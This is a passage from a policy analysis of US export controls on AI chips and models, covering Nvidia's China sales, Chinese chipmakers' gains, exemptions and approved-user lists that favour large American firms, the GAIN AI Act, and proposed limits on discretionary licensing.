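Schumacher's comparison doesn't establish that controls increase research. The 2022 rules covered the chips and machines that AI data centres need, so the affected companies also gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher offers this explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. The comparison can't show what the companies would have spent without the controls, but it does show that the controls didn't cause the cut in research that opponents feared.

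Both studies can be right, because an ordinary supplier shrinks when it loses a big Chinese customer, while one in a booming market may be barely affected. The harm therefore depends more on market conditions when a control takes effect than on the control itself.

American companies also seem to have put less effort into protecting their inventions in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent records in fields covered by American restrictions with those in other fields. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the restricted fields. Companies file patents where they expect to sell, so this is better evidence that American companies were giving up on the Chinese market than that they were inventing less.

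### What industry models project

Larger figures in the debate usually come from models of a complete break with China, which has not happened. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) starts from American chip companies' sales in China in 2024, about $77 billion, and removes part or all of them:

| Share of China sales lost | Lost sales a year | Lost research a year | Sales gained by mainland Chinese firms |
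|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25 per cent | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 50 per cent | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| All | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion | $9.1 billion |

Every column rises in proportion to the first because the model uses fixed ratios. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of revenue on research in 2024, so ITIF assumes they cut research by 17.7 cents for each dollar of lost sales. ITIF calls this conservative because companies often cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue falls. But a company whose other sales are growing may not cut research at all.

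The last column fits poorly with ITIF's broader argument. Even in a complete break, mainland Chinese firms pick up only 12 per cent of the sales that American firms lose. South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms each gain more than Chinese firms do. After five years the American share of the world chip market falls from 48 to 38 per cent, but the Chinese share rises only from 6.3 to 7.5 per cent.

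These gains for allies are partly assumed. ITIF divides the lost sales among countries by their 2022 share of the world market and assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. But the rule stops TSMC and the Korean memory makers from filling many of the orders that American companies lose. Where it applies, Chinese customers have to buy from Chinese suppliers or go without. The New York researchers did find that non-American companies already supplying the listed Chinese firms increased their revenue after the listings, and the effect was strongest for companies based in countries allied to the United States.

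A U.S. Chamber of Commerce fact sheet cites a 2020 Boston Consulting Group estimate that losing all sales to China would cost the US chip industry $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs. By ITIF's count, American companies still supplied half of China's chips in 2024, two years after the first broad controls. Measured losses so far are a small fraction of these projections.

### Nvidia's sales in China

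Nvidia's annual reports show that the early controls did not reduce its Chinese revenue for long. Its financial year ends in late January:

| Financial year | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26 per cent |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21 per cent |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17 per cent |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13 per cent |

These figures include graphics cards for games and other products besides AI chips. Nvidia's sales in China nearly tripled in the two years after the October 2022 rule because it kept designing chips that met the limits. China's share of the total still halved because sales elsewhere grew faster.

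The H20 ban of April 2025 caused Nvidia a measurable loss. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, the figure that ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* uses, but booked $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It also reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of orders in the quarter to April, and forecast that it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

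Even so, the company grew. It sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025 but gained $180 million from selling some of the stock elsewhere (Fortune, 2025). Finance chief Colette Kress told investors that data-centre revenue rose from the previous quarter despite a $4 billion fall in H20 revenue (AllMind, *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*).

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary by source. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it had fallen from about 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and by October he put it at zero. But the research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and was still the largest supplier, according to figures obtained by Reuters and reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share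 was about 64 per cent a year earlier.

| Maker | Share of AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34 per cent |
| Huawei | 28 per cent |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 per cent |
| Cambricon | 5 per cent |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 per cent |
| Hygon | 3 per cent |

IDC's count of 678,000 for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" H200 exports that Jeffrey Kessler described to Congress that July. IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included smuggled chips. The count may include weaker chips that need no licence, or stock that distributors already held. Huang's figure of zero probably refers to sales of Nvidia's current data-centre chips. He was lobbying against the controls, which gave him a reason to choose the most alarming definition.

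### How much of the Chinese gain came from Washington

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 over the same period, roughly twice Huawei's gain. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks also increased their shipments, and total shipments rose by about 5 per cent. Chinese buyers replaced the missing Nvidia chips in number but probably not in computing power, because Huawei's best chip of 2026 is about half as fast as an H100.

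Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times its very small revenue a year earlier. It took in 1.1 billion yuan of that in the first quarter, before Washington banned the H20, so the ban cannot have started the growth.

Forecasts give Chinese chipmakers a larger share of their home market than current shipments do. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* go further and project the 90 per cent share in the title. To reach it without leaving customers short, domestic makers would need far more memory than they can now get.

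No published figure divides these gains between the two governments, but the dates allow a rough division of Nvidia's losses:

1. **October 2022 to April 2025.** Washington barred the best chips, and Chinese companies bought record amounts of the weaker ones. Domestic makers gained a reason to exist in their customers' eyes, but not yet many of Nvidia's sales.
2. **April to July 2025.** Washington banned the H20 as well. The roughly $10 billion of sales that Nvidia reported or expected to lose in this period was Washington's doing.
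3. **August 2025 onwards.** Washington allowed the H20 and later the H200, and Beijing discouraged or rationed purchases. Nvidia had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and it sold about $50 million.

Beijing therefore caused most of the sales lost since August 2025, when Chinese chipmakers gained most. But it was not the only cause. Washington granted licences slowly and with conditions, and VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 investor call cites stronger Chinese competition as well as geopolitics. Beijing might also have been less willing to turn Nvidia away if Washington had not banned a chip and then allowed it again within four months.

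The New York study provides the best evidence that American controls themselves help Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies that BIS had listed formed more new relations with Chinese suppliers than unlisted Chinese companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Both groups were subject to the same national campaign for self-sufficiency, so the campaign alone can't explain the difference. But Beijing may have given listed companies extra help, which the comparison would count as an effect of the listing.

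### Foreign customers after the June shutdown

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 raised a different kind of cost, because it affected paying customers in friendly countries. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers and that China is most likely to benefit. He gives no figures for lost customers. Part of his argument also depends on the claim that other countries have abilities close to those of Mythos, which British and American tests of Kimi K3 that July did not support.

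Before the shutdown, CSIS's *Collateral Damage* had already suggested that companies in third countries might avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. It cited the New York finding that affected suppliers had won no new customers in allied countries. There may be other reasons for this, such as the time it takes to sell specialised parts to a new buyer.

Foreign competitors quickly saw an opportunity. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.2 as borderless. A supplier of downloadable models can honestly promise that, but a foreign company selling a hosted model can promise only that Washington has no direct control over it, and its own government might one day restrict access too.

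Customers' behaviour is harder to observe than suppliers' advertising. In 2026 a claim spread that Chinese open models had reached about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. The figure is possible for a given week, since the platform publishes rankings by tokens, but it is a poor measure of the world market.

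The 61 per cent is Chinese models' share of traffic among the top models, not across the whole platform. If the top models carried two-thirds of all traffic, Chinese models' share of the total would be 41 per cent, plus whatever traffic they had outside the top models.

Chinese models are often far cheaper than American ones. If their tokens cost a tenth as much, a 61 per cent share of tokens would bring in about 14 per cent of the revenue. Cheap models also attract the tasks that use the most tokens, such as coding by agents that reread the same files many times.

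OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and switch often. Its rankings leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from a model developer or a big cloud provider, which raises Chinese models' share. They also leave out anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines, which lowers it.

A study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in December 2025, analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly traffic over the preceding year and approached 30 per cent in some weeks. Their use had been growing quickly for months before the shutdown, so a high share in 2026 is not evidence that the shutdown drove customers away. Comparing the weeks just before and after 12 June would be a better test, and OpenRouter's users suit it because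 they can switch fastest.

Jin and colleagues found that American researchers, including those at companies, mention Chinese open models in their papers at about the same rate as Chinese researchers. But while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama appear often in American patents, Qwen and DeepSeek hardly ever do. Jin and colleagues think that lawyers and compliance staff filter out the Chinese names, which would mean that patents understate how much American companies rely on these models.

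Customers can switch hosted models easily, so their most likely response to the shutdown is to keep a Chinese or self-hosted model in reserve. That would cost Anthropic little revenue until the next shutdown order. Anthropic went public in November, so its published accounts may eventually show whether foreign sales slowed.

### Whether Nvidia could have sold more

Defenders of the controls reply that Nvidia did not lose the sales, because it had more customers than chips. The supply data support this. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that its cloud chips were sold out. In August 2026 Huang told analysts that demand was growing much faster than the 70 per cent Nvidia was forecasting for the next year, and that supply was the limit, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia raised its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according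 to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia also appears to have found other buyers without cutting prices. It kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to October 2026, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, but while factories were full, most sales there would have replaced sales to other customers.

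Nvidia did not run short of money for research either. Its operating expenses, most of which go on research, rose 57 per cent in a year to $9.2 billion a quarter. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times as much. A company with that much spare cash sets its research budget by what its engineers can usefully do, so another $10 billion from China would probably have gone to shareholders too.

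This reply applies only to factory capacity, which Nvidia can use for another product, and not to finished H20s, which few customers outside China wanted. It also does not apply to the ordinary suppliers in the New York study, whose revenue fell and stayed down. Even for factory capacity, it holds only while the shortage lasts. If demand for AI chips weakens while Nvidia is committed to buying $390 billion of supplies, the loss of Chinese customers will matter much more. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a lasting loss of market share could undermine American companies' ability to pay for the next generation of technology.

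Defenders also argue that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. ITIF's own figures for Beijing's national chip funds help them:

| Year | Size of fund |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

The first two funds came before the October 2022 controls, and the first also came before Huawei's listing. But the third is as large as the first two together, so Beijing may have sped up an existing plan. ITIF itself would keep the controls on chipmaking machines, because a country without the machines has much more trouble replacing what it can't buy.

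The last part of the reply is that the security gain may be worth the lost sales. Crosignani and colleagues cite a theoretical model by other economists in which broad restrictions on chips could leave the United States better off overall, even though its own companies lose. Sales figures can't settle that, but they can be converted into computing power. At the reported price of $27,000 for an H200, $50 billion a year would buy about 1.9 million of them annually. Together, those chips would provide more than twice China's official AI computing capacity in mid-2025 and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026.

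Huang's $50 billion figure is probably too high, but a lower figure would mean that the controls both cost Nvidia less and denied China fewer chips. If Beijing would have refused the chips anyway, as it mostly did in 2026, then the American limits had little effect on Nvidia's revenue or China's supply. Before 2025, when Chinese companies were buying every chip the rules allowed, stricter rules would have cost Nvidia more and kept more chips out of China.

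## How exemptions and licences favour some American firms

Controls also shift business between companies that are not suspected of wrongdoing. When the government restricts a chip or a model, it usually leaves some company free to keep buying or selling it, and that company gains on its rivals. The advantage may come from an exemption, an official list, a place in a queue, a private deal or being large enough to afford the paperwork.

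### The exemption for American-owned data centres

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. A Malaysian start-up that wants eight chips therefore generally needs a licence, while Microsoft can import tens of thousands without one. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have covered the start-up's order, but BIS formally removed that exception in November, according to Holland & Knight.

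A British or Japanese cloud company building in Johor needs a licence too. BIS can defend treating American companies differently by arguing that it can punish an American parent at home. But in the United Arab Emirates, BIS exempts pre-approved organisations, so a company there can qualify by passing a review, even if it is not American.

The five countries have about 5.5 gigawatts of data centres, or 7 to 9 per cent of the world's operating capacity, according to a DBS estimate in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. DBS expects the rule to hurt non-American cloud operators most, and the broker CGS International expects the biggest American cloud companies to benefit. Kenanga Investment Bank expects demand in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese ties, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs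 tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). These forecasts date from the rule's first days, and nobody has yet measured a shift.

Easier access to chips could also help a company secure data-centre space. Digital Realty, an American company that rents out such space, is choosing tenants for a 50-megawatt site in Singapore. Its Asia-Pacific head, Serene Nah, said it may lean towards companies that can import chips more easily. A local cloud company that has to wait months for a licence could therefore lose the site too. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity by tender, so finding another site might take years.

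The exemption covers both small and large American cloud companies, but the large ones have most of the foreign sites. In Malaysia, American companies account for about 30 per cent of the 8.4 gigawatts in signed power agreements, so much of the planned capacity could need licences.

Singapore and Malaysia have offered more supervision. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country could help American officials check companies and their use of chips. Malaysia is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and number of imported chips. If those records prove reliable, BIS will have less reason to exempt only American companies.

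### Compliance costs by size of firm

Much of the cost of the customer checks in the November rule is the same for any operator, because each needs a screening process, records and legal advice. Suppose that a basic programme costs $500,000 a year, and that an operator rents out H100s at $2 an hour for 70 per cent of the time:

| | Small operator | Large operator |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1,000 | 100,000 |
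| Yearly revenue | $12 million | $1.2 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 4 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

The large operator has more customers to check, so its actual cost would be higher and the gap smaller. American firms may also avoid some of the compliance work. Katten tells clients that exempt American recipients must report to BIS monthly, but Morrison Foerster interprets the rule as requiring the exporter to report.

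The best measurements of how legal risk pushes customers towards large suppliers come from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent, but they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most. Customers choose the supplier least likely to cause them legal trouble, which is often a large one, and Digital Realty reasons similarly about its tenants.

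### Lists of approved users

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 only for a list of American companies and agencies. If only one of two competing American security firms is on the list, it can search its clients' software for flaws with a model that few others can use, while its competitor has to rely on weaker ones. The list included no foreign firms, even from allied countries. There are no public data on whether approved firms won business this way, so the advantage is an inference from what the model can do.

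When developers and officials choose early partners together under the June executive order, a developer will naturally suggest customers it already knows. The review framework is secret, so a company that wants early access to a model can't check what it would have to show.

BIS keeps a similar list of approved chip designers. Under the November rule, a factory needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer is "approved" or "authorised". Holland & Knight points out that designers based in Israel cannot become authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. The original list, from January 2025, consisted mostly of large companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Google. New designers therefore face a delay at the factory that their established competitors avoid.

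### The GAIN AI Act and the queue for chips

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the version in U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). If Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company, the process would be:

1. Nvidia publishes a notice and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips.
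2. Any American buyer that asks gets priority if it takes real steps towards completing the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Nvidia applies for a licence to export whatever is left. It certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, foresees none in the next 12 months, and is not offering the Chinese buyer better terms.
4. BIS must refuse the licence if Nvidia cannot certify this.

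The GAIN AI Act's certificate matters more than its notice. Nvidia's cloud chips were sold out when senators introduced the bill, so a strict reading of the backlog rule would have banned its sales to China until the shortage ended. A loose reading would have allowed many of those sales, because the bill counts an order as backlog only if the seller cannot fill it within a standard delivery time, and standard times get longer in a shortage. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objects that this definition would let officials second-guess honest forecasts.

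Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) urged Senate leaders to support the GAIN AI Act because it would make chip sellers serve American customers before those in rival countries such as China. The bill would have done little for start-ups. It barred officials from choosing among American buyers, which left Nvidia free to favour its biggest customers. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argues that start-ups mainly lack money to buy chips, most of which go to a few large cloud companies. The bill also exempted chips that a company designs and makes solely for its own use, which would have covered any in-house processors that Google and Amazon do not sell.

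Another clause would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to most countries without a licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have needed strong security, a yearly audit or attestation, and most of its computing power in the United States. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill and favoured this clause. Amazon and Microsoft may have wanted it more than priority for chips. Brookings quotes executives of both companies telling investors in late October 2025 that electrical power was a bigger constraint than chips, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, added that chips might become the limit later. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but it opposed the bill.

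Brookings also argues that giving Americans first refusal would lower the price of American chips worldwide, because foreign buyers would know that they could lose a deal at the last minute. That is plausible for Chinese buyers, but other foreign buyers would face no such risk, and in a shortage many of them would be waiting for the same chips. The American Action Forum warns of limits on global sales and on chips for games consoles, but the Senate text of the GAIN AI Act applies only to countries of concern and excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* is right that the bill would cover chips made to comply with earlier limits, such as the H20. It covers any data-centre chip with a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20 reaches 4,000.

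David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* counts this as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon. Weeks later, BIS adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 terms for the H200, which require that sales to China not cause delays for American customers but give those customers no public notice or right to buy first.

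### Individual bargains

The H200 terms cap a product's exports to China at half of its past American shipments. A designer that has sold 10,000 chips in the US can therefore send only 5,000, and one with no American sales can send none. The cap protects American supply, but although it is a general rule, it favours the companies that already sell the most in the US.

The revenue-sharing deal of August 2025 was even less open. President Trump announced it for Nvidia and AMD, with no published regulation under which other companies could seek the same terms.

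The Pentagon also bargained over contracts. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it had three other suppliers when it shut Anthropic out in February 2026. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility. Those limits sound much like the ones Anthropic lost its contract over, but OpenAI tied its limits to existing law, while Anthropic wanted terms that went further.

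The amount of work that moved to each competitor isn't public. Anthropic claims losses far larger than its Pentagon contract, so most of them would have to come from business with other customers.

### When a competitor or investor raises the alarm

The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells competing models of its own. The evidence for Amazon's role varies in strength:

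| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers wrote the report on the jailbreak | Anthropic has confirmed it |
| The report set off the order | Anthropic and the administration agree |
| Andy Jassy raised the matter with the White House | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would not confirm or deny it |
| Amazon wanted the models withdrawn to gain an advantage | Inference only |

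Amazon's financial interests are evidence against the last claim. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service and owns part of Anthropic, so a shutdown cost it money. The clearest beneficiaries were rivals such as OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Nothing public suggests that they had any part in the report.

Officials can't ignore reports from companies with a stake in the outcome, because competitors and cloud providers employ many of the people able to find such flaws. But they can check whether other products have the same flaw. Anthropic compared its model with others only after the order. If officials had made that comparison before issuing the order and published the result, they could have shown why they singled out one company, or found that they had no good reason to.

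### Whether large laboratories want regulation to burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking it by spreading fear, and some investors and supporters of open-weight models have made similar accusations against other large laboratories.

The AI laboratories' proposals only partly fit the charge that they seek rules that favour themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license models above some level of capability, and said the burden should not fall on small companies. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed disclosure rules for developers above a threshold, such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It also endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which became law that September. The law's full requirements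 apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

Reaching that computing threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, at $2 an hour. No small firm will cross it by accident today. But if chips get seven times faster in four years at the same hourly price, the cost falls to about $20 million. Start-ups would then rely mainly on the revenue test to avoid the heavier duties. Under that test, though, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could build a dangerous model and still face the lighter duties.

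Large developers have also opposed rules aimed mainly at them. In 2024, OpenAI campaigned against an earlier California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have opposed such a high threshold and supported a lower one.

The charge of favouritism is stronger where a rule requires permission before release. A licence takes staff and time, which an established company can spare more easily. Conditions written for hosted models can also be impossible for open-weight developers to meet, since they can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Anthropic supports strict limits on China's access to chips, which also hold back some of its competitors. Its position is consistent with both self-interest and a sincere worry about security. Nobody outside the company can tell which matters more, so it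 is easier to judge a rule by who has to comply with it than by its supporters' motives.

### When fewer firms help and when they weaken control

Dealing with a few firms can make a control work, as the list of approved Mythos 5 users showed. BIS can also inspect five large cloud operators more thoroughly than 500 small ones. The case for concentration is strongest when the item is dangerous, few people need it, and officials could replace any supplier that broke the rules.

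The last condition often fails. The military kept using Claude after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. Agencies also kept using Microsoft's software after Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. A federal review board later blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company, but agencies had few practical alternatives.

Control is also weaker when officials depend on a company for information. Until BIS listed Megaspeed, Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it served as a government ban. Each exemption that drives out a smaller competitor increases this dependence, because officials have fewer other companies to rely on when a favoured one refuses a request or makes a serious mistake.

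### Remedies for discretionary licensing

The Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said how it will weigh applications from data centres that serve Chinese companies, and suggests that companies raise the point in public comments, which Morrison Foerster says are open until 19 January 2027. BIS could publish its criteria. It could also replace the nationality exemption with security conditions that any operator could meet. The GAIN AI Act's "trusted" status is a partial model. It would have required officials to consult the public and write down the standards, but it was open only to Americans. Restoring the exception for small orders would help the companies least able to pay for lawyers.

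Exact criteria are also easier to evade. Nvidia, for example, designed chips to fit just under the export limits. But this is a weak reason to keep the requirements for trusted partners secret, because a company that improves its security to meet them has done what officials wanted.

A 1995 executive order tells agencies to resolve export licence applications within 90 days or refer them to the President, although officials can pause the count. Is-informed letters have no similar deadline for becoming public rules. Congress could make each letter lapse after a few months unless BIS published a rule covering every comparable product. Officials could still act immediately, but they would soon have to explain why they had restricted only one company.

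The Export Control Reform Act shields BIS from most ordinary court challenges, and Congress could narrow that protection for orders aimed at a single American firm. Lawmakers have instead concentrated on reviewing licences. Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House version, which a committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution, but the President can veto such a resolution, so lawmakers would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a deal that he had negotiated himself.
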